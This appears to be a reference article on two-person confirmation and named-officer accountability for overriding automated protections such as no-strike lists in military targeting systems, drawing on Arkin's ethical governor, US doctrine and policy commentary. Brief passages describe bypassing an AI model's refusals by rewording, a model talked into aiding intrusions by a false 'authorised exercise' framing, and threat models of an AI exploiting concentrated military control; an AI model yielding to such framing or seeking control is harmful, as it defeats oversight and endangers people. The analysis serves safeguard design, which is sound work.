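# Two-person confirmation and personal legal accountability for overriding protections in military AI systems

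## Automated protections, overrides and the two safeguards

Two-person confirmation and personal legal accountability are proposed safeguards for overriding military systems that can block or flag an attack. Some weapons and targeting software contain rules that do this. A targeting program might, for example, block the assignment of a bomb to a building that a database lists as a hospital. Such rules are sometimes wrong because databases go out of date and buildings change hands, so armed forces have to decide who may override them. Under one proposal, a commander may do so only if a second authorised person agrees and a named officer is legally accountable for the decision. The main alternatives are to let one commander decide or to make certain rules impossible to switch off in the field.

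A protection here is a rule built into a weapon or targeting system that blocks, delays or flags an attack. An override is a human decision to go ahead with an attack that a protection has blocked.

Suppose a drone crew watches armed men carry crates into a building on the edge of a town. The commander requests a strike, but the targeting system blocks it because the building is coded as a hospital on the no-strike list, a military database of places that forces may not attack without special approval. The commander has reports that the staff and patients left two months ago, and believes the listing is out of date. If so, the block is protecting an arms store, but if the reports are wrong or some patients stayed behind, an override will kill people the listing was meant to protect. Nobody in the command post can be certain, and the crates may be gone by evening.

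### Kinds of protection

The simplest protection is a check against a no-strike list, in which the software compares a proposed target's location with stored locations and reacts to a match. A geographic limit is cruder because it confines a weapon to one area or keeps it out of another regardless of what is there. An abort rule operates after launch and calls off the attack if a condition fails, for instance if the weapon loses track of its target or a bus drives into view.

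Harm thresholds depend on an estimate, by analysts or software, of how many civilians a strike is likely to kill. An estimate above a set limit stops the attack or sends it to a higher authority. US forces called this limit the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the manual for such estimates, a target was "sensitive" if the estimate exceeded the cutoff, and some sensitive targets needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the same manual, however, the estimating method "should not be used as the sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. The cutoff values left US doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, but people still argue about them. Sarah Holewinski, Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said they forced a conversation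 about civilian deaths, while the Pentagon defended its estimating process as rigorous and regularly updated.

The newest protection is refusal by an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained to refuse certain requests, so one built into a military's targeting software may decline to help plan a strike. Nobody can look up and correct a refusal as they could a list entry. A user may also get past it by rewording the request, which amounts to an unrecorded override.

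Governments and vendors disagree about whether such limits should exist. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. The memorandum does not mention refusals. The order would probably cover a refusal that a vendor trained into its model on its own initiative, but not a hospital check that the armed forces had requested.

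### How a hospital gets onto the US no-strike list, and off it

The 2015 manual sets out the procedure for the list in some detail. A later edition has replaced it, so particulars may have changed.

Commands, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments can nominate a site for the list by reporting its name, coordinates and outline and, if they know them, the number of people there and their working hours. Each site gets a category code for its function. Hospitals have their own code and belong to Category I, the more sensitive of two classes, along with schools, places of worship, refugee camps, embassies and dams. Category II includes housing, markets and most power stations. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks entries for errors such as duplicates, mismatched names and coordinates that point to a city centre. The combatant commander, who heads all US forces in a region, approves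 the list and sends it to every level of command. If a site is in danger, the command may add it before anyone has verified it.

Taking a site off the no-strike list is harder. Only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change its status, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. Before a strike, the command must remove the site from the list, give it a second, "hostile" code, place it on a target list, and record the time and the reason. A hospital that still treats patients but also serves a military purpose has further protection. Citing the First Geneva Convention, the manual notes that the hospital's protection may cease only after a due warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, has gone unheeded.

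The commander in the example would therefore normally have to send the case upwards. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed a unit to attack a listed site without waiting for the paperwork if intelligence confirmed the site's military use and the strike was urgent, or if troops were taking fire from it. The manual doesn't require a second person to agree in these cases, although the rules of engagement for a particular operation might. The first exception therefore depends heavily on what counts as confirmation, and the person who wants the strike may be the one who decides that.

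A listing could go stale. The imagery behind a harm estimate had to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the force commander waived the rule and intelligence showed no sign of change. According to a footnote, this limit implies no standard for updating the database itself, so a hospital's entry could be much older than the images analysts used to assess a strike on the building next door.

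Even so, the list is not a protection in the software sense, because displaying it does not stop a strike. According to the manual, people were to check each target against the latest list before an attack, and battle management systems could show the list as a map overlay. A commander who strikes a marked building has not overridden anything, and the software may have no record that anyone noticed the symbol. With the same data, a system could instead require confirmation, hold the request for review, or refuse to pass the coordinates to a weapon.

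Few systems seem to go that far. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for collateral damage estimation and proportionality into the architecture of military AI, and doubt that doing so is technically possible. Proportionality requires judgement, because it means weighing expected civilian harm against military gain. Matching a location against a list is much easier to engineer, but it carries over every error in the list. The manual warned that coordinates taken from coarse imagery were too inaccurate for automated tools. If a hospital's stored position is wrong, an automatic block will protect some other building and leave the hospital exposed.

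### Overrides and vetoes

A veto is a human decision to stop something the system would otherwise do. It is the opposite of an override, but writers on military AI often use one word for both. When Assaad and Dorsey argue that people must keep the authority to override a system's recommendations, they mainly mean the power to reject a target the software has proposed, which is a veto.

The difference between an override and a veto matters because mistakes in each harm different people. A mistaken override leads to an attack that should not have happened and cannot be undone. A mistaken veto usually means a missed opportunity, such as failing to destroy an arms store, but if an operator stops a defensive system from shooting down an incoming missile, people on the operator's own side may die. Still, the usual case for adding a second person applies only to overrides, where requiring two signatures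 makes a protection harder to remove. Requiring two signatures for a veto would make an attack harder to stop.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, also affects vetoing a strike and overriding a block differently. Experimenters have found this bias in several kinds of operator. Someone who defers to the machine will veto too seldom and let bad strikes through. The same deference ought to make people slow to override a block. But one component of a modern targeting system may rank a building as a high-value target while another blocks the strike because the building is coded as a hospital. A tired commander can then override the block out of deference to the ranking.

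### The second approver and the named officer

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. A dual key is a two-person rule in which the two keys belong to different organisations or states. When the rule governs overrides, the person requesting one needs the agreement of a second approver. The roboticist Ronald Arkin sketched an override procedure along these lines for armed robots in the 2000s. In the hospital case, the second approver could be an officer at a higher headquarters with newer imagery and no stake in the strike, or the commander's deputy, who sits at the next desk and reads the same reports. Both arrangements satisfy the rule as stated, but they differ greatly in how likely they are to catch a mistake.

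Personal liability means that an individual, and not only the state, can face prosecution or another legal penalty for an act. The proposal attaches it to a named responsible officer, whom the record identifies before the act as legally answerable for the override. Command responsibility differs in that it makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish. It therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake about an old listing may not be one. Naming an officer settles who must answer for the decision before anyone knows how the strike will turn out.

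An armed force could adopt either safeguard without the other, and current policy proposals tend to do so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend that the Pentagon designate a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully, but do not ask for a second approver. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, focuses on what happens after a mission goes wrong. It proposes set procedures for reporting and investigation, and a mishap database like the one the military keeps for aviation safety. It also cautions against holding the authority to release autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels, and that concern would apply fairly strongly to a distant second approver.

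### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy in this area depends on whether a system is an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets and leaves the attack decision to people. When a decision-support system blocks the strike on the hospital, a person is there to consider an override. An autonomous weapon may block the same strike an hour after launch, when it has no radio link, and an override is then possible only if someone authorised it beforehand.

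The boundary is not firm. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the official categories.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on the subject. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive chiefly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. It also requires that a weapon complete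 its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or seek further input from an operator.

Directive 3000.09 barely addresses overrides. It uses the word in defining operator-supervised weapons, where it means the operator's power to veto what the weapon is doing. It contains no rule on who may proceed against a protection, how many people must agree, or what record they must leave. Deveraux finds more generally that the policy sets a demanding approval process for developing autonomous weapons but gives only limited guidance on using them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems at all. So if the block on the hospital comes from targeting software rather than the weapon, the directive does not govern what the commander does next.

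That could change, because the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, and it is unclear whether one exists internally. In Congress, a version of the annual defence bill would write parts of the directive into law, including a duty to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but like the directive, it does not define human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum, so any new rules on overrides may not be public.

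## The case for requiring two people and a named responsible officer

Directive 3000.09 contains no procedure for overrides, although the US Army had paid for the design of one before the directive was first issued. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, who ran a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, proposed the work to the Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) lists the project's two aims as surveying opinion on lethal robots and building a controller that would hold such a robot to the laws of war and its rules of engagement. The design let one person stop the robot from firing but required two people to override the controller's refusal to fire.

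### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. It then compares the attack with coded prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and stops the attack if it matches any of them.

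If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether the mission's rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack targets of that kind. If they don't, the robot does not fire. Finally, the governor checks proportionality. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release point that would do the least damage. If that damage is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

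Arkin's group tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, based on a real decision by US forces in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, the drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery inside its approved attack area. The cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The group had made up the weapon and damage figures, so the scenarios show how the rules work together, but not whether a real drone could recognise a hospital.

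The governor can only block, but a second component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people in charge. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes what the advisor does before and during a mission. Before the mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The operator then reads and accepts each obligation, followed by any prohibition that has changed since the training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission, which makes this procedure an early form of the named responsible officer requirement.

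During the mission, the advisor handles overrides. If the governor has blocked an attack, the screen shows each prohibition the attack would break and why, along with expert opinion on similar cases and, on request, the text of the relevant law. The operator ticks each prohibition to be overridden, one at a time, and the rest stay in force. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, then authorise the override with separate codes.

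Arkin and colleagues adapted the two codes from a 2007 safety rule for unmanned systems. The system must receive two different, validated messages in the right order from two authorised sources, and neither may come from the platform that launches the weapon. It then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers and "International Authorities". The software keeps checking the attack after the override. If the attack would still break a rule, the software displays a warning and the operator must confirm again before firing.

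Stopping an attack is much simpler. The operator can do it alone and at once from the console, without reading any explanation first. A table in the technical report sets out the four possible cases, which come down to the following:

| Governor permits firing? | Operator intervenes? | Robot can fire? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The block stands |
| No | Yes | Yes | Override, which needs two people |
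| Yes | No | Yes | The attack goes ahead |
| Yes | Yes | No | Veto, which needs one person |

Arkin and colleagues call both kinds of intervention overrides and combine them in one logical operation, an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's setting whenever the operator intervenes. Taken literally, that would be dangerous. If a bus drove into view and the operator hit the stop control just as the governor withdrew its own permission, the operator's signal would change the governor's "no" to a "yes". The written description avoids this problem because the stop control there sets the permission to "no" whatever it was before. Anyone building such a system should follow the written description and keep the two controls separate.

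Arkin and colleagues called their own override "generally not recommended" and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the robot could only err by not firing. They were wary because they saw an override as permission to break the laws of war. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they held that a commander might do this only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt.

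The commander in the hospital example claims that the building is no longer a hospital, so the law no longer protects it and the block is based on outdated information. That is a much better reason to allow an override than the one Arkin had in mind. The second approver can also check the evidence on whether the patients have gone. The two-person proposal is therefore strongest when it allows people to override mistaken blocks but not the ban on unlawful attacks.

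An override also changes who is to blame. In Arkin's scheme, it turns the robot from an autonomous agent into an extension of the soldier, and the people who authorised it accept all responsibility for what follows. The project's survey suggests that many people would agree. Respondents held the soldier most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot under direct control, and blamed its designer 31% less than the designer of an autonomous one. A majority (59%) also thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. However, the typical respondent was a young Western man who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

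Nobody has shown that the scheme makes soldiers behave better. Arkin's group built only part of the advisor, mainly the steps before a mission. In the feasibility test, an experimenter acted as a new user, and the right obligations and warnings appeared on the screen. The group planned further experiments to test whether the advice would change users' decisions. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use the work. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project.

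### Replacing the soldiers who could refuse

Arkin's second signature guards against an operator who wants to fire but should not. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, is more concerned with a top commander who gives a criminal order. Today that commander needs other people to carry it out, and they may question the order, delay, or refuse because it is plainly illegal. Armies depend on obedience and leave little room for such resistance, but even that little keeps the whole force from automatically carrying out a bad order.

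Automation removes people who could refuse an order. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly under the direction of a crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could hesitate. The next step is a lead drone that takes an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why automation should stop at any particular rank. In the extreme case, one person commands a force in which nobody else can refuse. The danger grows well before then, as control of a decisive share of the force is concentrated in fewer points. A hacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system pursuing its own aims could exploit those points.

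States with nuclear weapons already have to control overwhelming force that is in a few hands, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their practice:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on hardening the systems that carry orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one point of control can reach, and avoids weaknesses that all parts of the force share. A breach then causes partial damage.
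- Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. More than one party has to agree before the force acts, or people and systems lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control against hackers and malfunctions. Soundness restricts the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it. In the hospital example, authentication would prove that the request came from the commander, and containment would limit how many weapons the command could release. Neither would establish whether the patients had left. Checking that is the second approver's job, so two-person confirmation is the kind of safeguard Torges expects commanders to resist. Armed forces may not adopt it unless a minister or legislature requires it.

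Torges writes about catastrophes in which someone gains control of much of an army, which are far larger events than a single wrongful strike. But ordinary targeting may also be losing some of its natural pauses. In Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, one person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Small Wars Journal (2026). Wilbanks and Chappell write in Just Security (July 2026) that US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, ten times what they could process before Maven. Requiring an extra approval for blocked targets would restore a pause where it matters most.

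Even where soldiers remain, refusal is a weak safeguard because the person who refuses takes the risk. Duffy (2026), in *Those who execute military orders carry all the risk*, makes this point about US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a last resort that assumes commanders and lawyers have already settled the legal questions. When they have not, a junior service member who refuses and turns out to be wrong may face a court-martial, while those who made the decision are shielded from that risk. A second approver is in a better position because the rule requires their agreement, so they can withhold it as part of the job without disobeying anyone.

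*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published, like Torges's article, by the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of political power. It proposes that no individual should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or require approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a veto for judges. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's systems is not present in all the military's AI.

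A commander's deputy lacks independence as a second approver because the deputy depends on the commander for promotion. The suggested judicial veto would avoid this problem, but asking a judge about every old entry on a no-strike list would be absurd. An officer outside the commander's own chain of command would have some of a judge's independence.

Forethought also warns that overly cautious rules can be burdensome, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. The coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but the warning also applies to simple software. A military would probably abandon a two-person rule for every strike within the first week of a war, but it would be more likely to keep a rule that applies only after a protection has blocked an attack.

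### Why both safeguards

The argument for requiring two people and a named responsible officer has three premises: overrides should be rare, a wrongful override may be impossible to undo, and whoever has the power to lift a protection should answer for using it.

Experience with alarms shows why confirmation requests need to be rare. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with obscure error messages, and operators had to press "P" to proceed. Most of the errors meant nothing, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly repeated an overdose. By the time investigators found the software faults, the machine had given six patients overdoses, three of them fatal.

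Adding a second operator would probably not have helped, since both would have learned to press the key. Two-person confirmation therefore depends on the protections seldom blocking legitimate attacks. If half the hospitals on a no-strike list closed years ago, approvers will soon expect every listing to be wrong. A high rate of approved overrides suggests the list needs correcting.

The second premise matters because a wrongful refusal, unlike a wrongful strike, usually leaves some options open. The arms store may still be there tomorrow, or troops may be able to intercept the weapons on the road. But sometimes the chance is lost, and the weapons later kill people.

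Some invented figures show what the trade involves. Suppose commanders make 100 override requests and ten are mistaken. A second approver turns down half of the mistaken requests and a tenth of the sound ones. The result is that five wrongful strikes do not happen, and neither do nine legitimate ones. The rule is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is at least 1.8 times as bad as a missed opportunity. More generally, let *w* be the share of requests that are mistaken, *s* the share of mistaken requests that the approver stops, and *f* the share of sound requests that the approver stops. If *H* is the harm of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of a missed one, the second approver does more good than harm when

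*w* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *f* × *M*.

This leaves out the harm done by delaying the strikes that go ahead. The inequality also implies a weaker case when mistaken requests are rare. If only one request in 100 is mistaken and the approver is no better at telling them apart, a wrongful strike has to be at least about 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity to justify the extra approval. That may well be true of striking a full hospital to destroy a few crates of rifles, but it probably isn't true of striking an empty warehouse that someone listed as protected by mistake. The extra approval therefore makes most sense for the most sensitive sites, and only if the approver can tell good requests from bad ones.

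The third premise is that people who hold power should be accountable for how they use it. Without a recorded name, responsibility for a bad strike can spread across the analyst who entered the data, the company that wrote the software, the operator and the commander. It may also be impossible to reconstruct what happened. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether AI was involved (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

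A name in the record could deter a careless override, and Arkin hoped that an automatic message to military lawyers would have that effect. Even if the record deterred nobody, investigators would know whom to question, and a commander who had checked the evidence properly could prove it.

The two safeguards also make up for each other's weaknesses. When two people sign and no officer is named as responsible, each can assume that the other is. Naming an officer gives that person a strong reason to be careful, but he or she may still be tired or badly informed, so the rule also gives a second person the power to refuse.

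The strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war is the closest recent case. Hehir puts the dead at nearly 200 children and teachers. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames a database that nobody had updated, as Small Wars Journal reports. According to the most recent reporting cited in Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated information. If that is right, they overrode a protection that had caught the problem. A rule requiring outside agreement would have made someone else look at the age of the data.

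The two-person requirement would have applied to the strike only if the warning about old data counted as a block. A check triggered only by the no-strike list would have let the strike through if the school was not on the list. The proposal therefore has to cover warnings about old data as well as listed sites.

### An override gate for the hospital

An override gate keeps a blocked attack from going ahead until it has the required approvals. The design below combines Arkin's procedure with ideas from two articles that Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

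Oktenli would put the binding check outside the AI model, at the point where the system acts, because people can persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. In an attack disclosed in November 2025, intruders got an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into roughly 30 organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. In the hospital example, the check would be a separate component between the targeting software and the weapon. It would pass on the coordinates only with a valid approval, however persuasive the request or highly ranked the target.

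When the commander requests the strike, the screen shows why the system blocked it. The commander needs to see that the building is coded as a hospital, who supplied the entry and when someone last verified it. The commander knows what to dispute if the entry is four years old, and may drop the request if someone confirmed it last week.

To proceed despite the block, the commander has to state in writing why it is wrong and attach the evidence. Here the commander claims that staff and patients left two months ago. "Military necessity" would not be enough, because nobody could check it. If some patients are still there, the commander must instead argue that the hospital has lost its protection through military use, and the second approver should ask whether anyone has given the required warning.

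The request goes to a second approver outside the commander's unit, perhaps a duty officer at a higher headquarters with a lawyer and an intelligence analyst at hand. Arkin suggested the operator's immediate superior, but that person may want the strike just as much. A second signature based only on the commander's summary adds very little, so the approver should see the evidence before the commander's conclusion and be able to look for more. For example, recent imagery might show an ambulance at the back entrance, or a call to a medical charity might establish that one ward is still open.

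If both agree, each approves with their own credentials on a separate device. The gate checks that the two approvals come from different authorised people and refer to the same request, so that the commander cannot borrow a colleague's login or reuse an earlier approval. The commander is also entered as the named responsible officer and accepts that role before the strike, much as Arkin's operator typed a name before a mission. The second approver answers for the quality of the review. Making one named person responsible for the override itself is better than letting two people share that responsibility vaguely.

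The approval covers only the attack the commander requested, on one building with a particular weapon. It does not remove the hospital from the no-strike list or permit an attack on the clinic across the road. Other protections stay on, as they did in Arkin's scheme when the operator did not select them for override. If the expected blast would reach an apartment block next door, the harm threshold can still stop the strike.

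The approval also expires after a few hours, but the situation can change sooner. In his second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a permission should be tied to the evidence that justified it and should lapse if that evidence changes. If a bus full of people pulls up at the building, the approval should end at once, even with an hour left, and restoring it should take more than one clear camera image. Oktenli wants permission to be reduced immediately but restored slowly, partly because an enemy could otherwise use brief bursts of jamming to control when a weapon is allowed to fire. Until impact, any operator who sees something wrong can veto the attack alone if the weapon can still receive the signal.

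The gate keeps a log of the reason for the block, the evidence, both people's identities, the times and the result, and sends a copy to military lawyers outside the unit. It should also record requests that the second approver refused. Otherwise a commander could try one approver after another until somebody agreed, and no one would notice. If the hospital had closed, the log should be used to correct the no-strike list so that the next commander does not face the same block. Arms Control Today describes a US Senate committee's proposal for a repository of AI failures and near misses, which could hold some of this material.

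The settings need protection too, because a commander who can switch off the gate or add a friend to the list of approvers can bypass the two-person check. Arkin's group required two keys to change the coded laws of war, and changing the list of sites, the time limits or the names of the approvers should also require two keys.

If the second approver refuses, does not answer or loses the connection, the attack does not go ahead. Oktenli recommends this default because a system that acts unless someone objects can finish before anyone has reviewed the decision. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). With refusal as the default, slow approval delays the attack instead of letting it proceed unchecked.

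After a refusal, the drone can keep watching the building and follow any vehicle that leaves, which may give the approver the missing evidence. An enemy who knows the rule may still store weapons in listed buildings and jam the radio link to prevent approval. Oktenli answers a similar objection by arguing that giving a weapon full permission when its information is poor does not defeat the jamming. That is true, but it does not recover the crates if someone moves them before the link returns.

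## The case for leaving the decision to one commander

The commander outside the hospital may lose the crates while a duty officer at a higher headquarters looks for newer imagery. Leaving the decision to one commander would remove the second officer's confirmation but keep the rest of the override gate, including the named responsible officer and the log.

One objection to requiring a second approver is that it causes delay. This matters most in air defence, where an operator may have only seconds, and much less in a strike on a building. Another objection is that it divides responsibility. Suppose the approver refuses a strike, and weapons from the building kill six soldiers that night. The commander can say the request was sound, while the approver can say the evidence was thin. If the approver agrees and the strike hits full wards, each can blame the other for signing.

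### Unity of command

Unity of command is the principle that all forces working on a task take orders from one commander, who answers for the result. Armed forces value it because two commanders may give troops conflicting orders or lose time settling disagreements, and because a superior investigating a failure needs to know whom to ask.

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) gives the authority to command to an individual, never to a group. It links responsibility (the duty to do something), authority (the power to do it) and accountability (answering for the outcome), and treats responsibility as making little sense without the other two. A commander whose attack an outsider can stop is responsible for the mission without having full authority over it, which is a serious argument against a second approver.

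Australian military doctrine holds commanders accountable for whatever happens under their command, even if they knew nothing about it and were not at fault. Its example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen that led to a serviceman's death, the loss of an aircraft and between four and 12 civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command testified publicly that he was responsible for all of it, so nobody had to work out which officer was accountable. However, accepting responsibility in public is not a legal penalty, and the Australian Defence Force notes that accountability is mostly not about punishment. Unity of command makes clear who is accountable for a strike, but it does not settle what consequences that person would face.

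Having a single decision-maker does not prevent mistakes either. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told a superior that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

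Accountability was very clear, but it came too late to help the wounded. A second approver who heard the same reports would probably have agreed to fire. Ramos thinks AI that could flag contradictions in the information might have changed the outcome, though he wants people to keep the decision to kill. His view supports having a protection, but it leaves open what a commander should do when a warning contradicts three trusted sources.

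Unity of command can survive a second approver. Commanders already work within limits that others set, such as rules of engagement, and under the 2015 US manual the decision to strike a listed site normally goes to a higher commander. An approver who can only withhold consent gives no orders to the commander's troops. The arrangement works most smoothly if the approver is higher in the same chain of command, because that person also answers for the mission and would have to explain a refusal that left an arms store intact. An officer outside the chain is more independent but has less to lose by refusing. An armed force that wants an independent check therefore has to give up some unity of command.

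The case for one commander also assumes that the commander knows enough. US Army doctrine, reprinted in The Lightning Press' *Mission command*, favours letting subordinates decide because no single person knows enough to make every important decision. That is a good reason to trust the commander at the hospital over a general far away, but also a reason for the commander to consult someone with newer pictures.

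Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. With such systems, a commander may be solely responsible for hundreds of strikes without having considered each one as Ramos considered the order to fire.

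### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux, a US Army major, writes about launching autonomous weapons and does not discuss second approvers. His reasoning still counts against them, because he locates most human judgement before the launch. He argues that people always control an autonomous weapon, since they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. To fill the gap he sees in US guidance on using such weapons, he proposes four pillars:

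- Certification requires planners and operators to earn a qualification in autonomous weapons through coursework and simulated missions.
- Authority covers what a commander must do before a launch and which level of command may order it.
- Restrictions come from a planning checklist that fixes flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the time a weapon may run without human contact.
- Accountability means that people answer for an attack on the wrong target, after an investigation of the whole mission. Deveraux adds that the Army need not dismiss a commander or operator every time.

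Deveraux makes his main claim in the second pillar. He wants policy to affirm that when a certified staff plans a lawful attack, the planning itself satisfies the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement. He draws on Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who considers the requirement met if the weapon's use follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work thinks direct control over every part of an engagement would overburden people in combat.

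Deveraux warns that if only the secretary of war or a regional commander could approve a launch, units would rarely get to use what is meant to be a tactical weapon. He would keep release authority for the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory, at the level of a division or joint task force, and let brigades or even battalions release others. This is a strong objection to sending every launch to a distant headquarters, but a much weaker one to a rule about overrides. A brigade that launched 200 drones in a day and sought to override three blocked attacks would need three outside approvals, compared with 200 if every launch needed one.

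One of Deveraux's imagined missions shows how the pillars work together. Armed drones circle over a road that the enemy must use to bring up fuel and ammunition. Certified operators help plan the mission, and a published order authorises it. The drones may attack only if they find at least three vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier, and perhaps only during hours that fit a friendly offensive. If communications are poor or the road lies deep in enemy territory, the drones continue unsupervised. Headquarters staff may then not know when an attack happens, so they use reconnaissance afterwards to check the results. Drones that find nothing report for instructions, return to base or fly to an area set aside for self-destruction.

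Now suppose the drones also have a protection for medical vehicles. On the second night, one finds five lorries that fit the plan, but its camera detects a red cross on the third and the software blocks the attack. The convoy may be evacuating wounded people, or the enemy may have painted the emblem on an ammunition truck. The planners could not have weighed these possibilities, because they knew nothing about this convoy and the block came after they had finished planning. Planners can decide in advance that a blocked drone holds fire, who receives the video and which blocks one officer may lift, but someone still has to look at the lorries and judge what they are carrying.

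Deveraux's own account of US policy and earlier weapons supports this reply. He regards the directive's rule on stopping or seeking further input as a burden for units with poor communications, but that rule leaves unforeseen cases to fresh human judgement. He also cites Work on why the Pentagon never fielded the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which searched an area for its own targets. Pentagon leaders feared it would attack the wrong ones, especially as the search area expanded or the mission lasted longer. Planners can know less about what a weapon will find when it searches for longer or over a larger area.

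His better argument for the officer on the spot is that the certainty needed about a target depends on the situation. A preplanned strike near civilians calls for a high degree of certainty, while troops about to lose their position have to act on less. An approver in a quiet headquarters may not grasp how desperate the situation is. An exception for troops under fire, like the one in the 2015 manual, would address this concern and keep the second approver for other strikes.

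### The white van

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, goes further in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van comes into view. It may be harmless or it may be carrying explosives. Soldiers consider how it moves, the time of day, whether it is close to a known threat and whether the driver's behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro disputes the common belief that only a human can weigh such cues. He argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which he considers a poor basis for deciding to kill someone.

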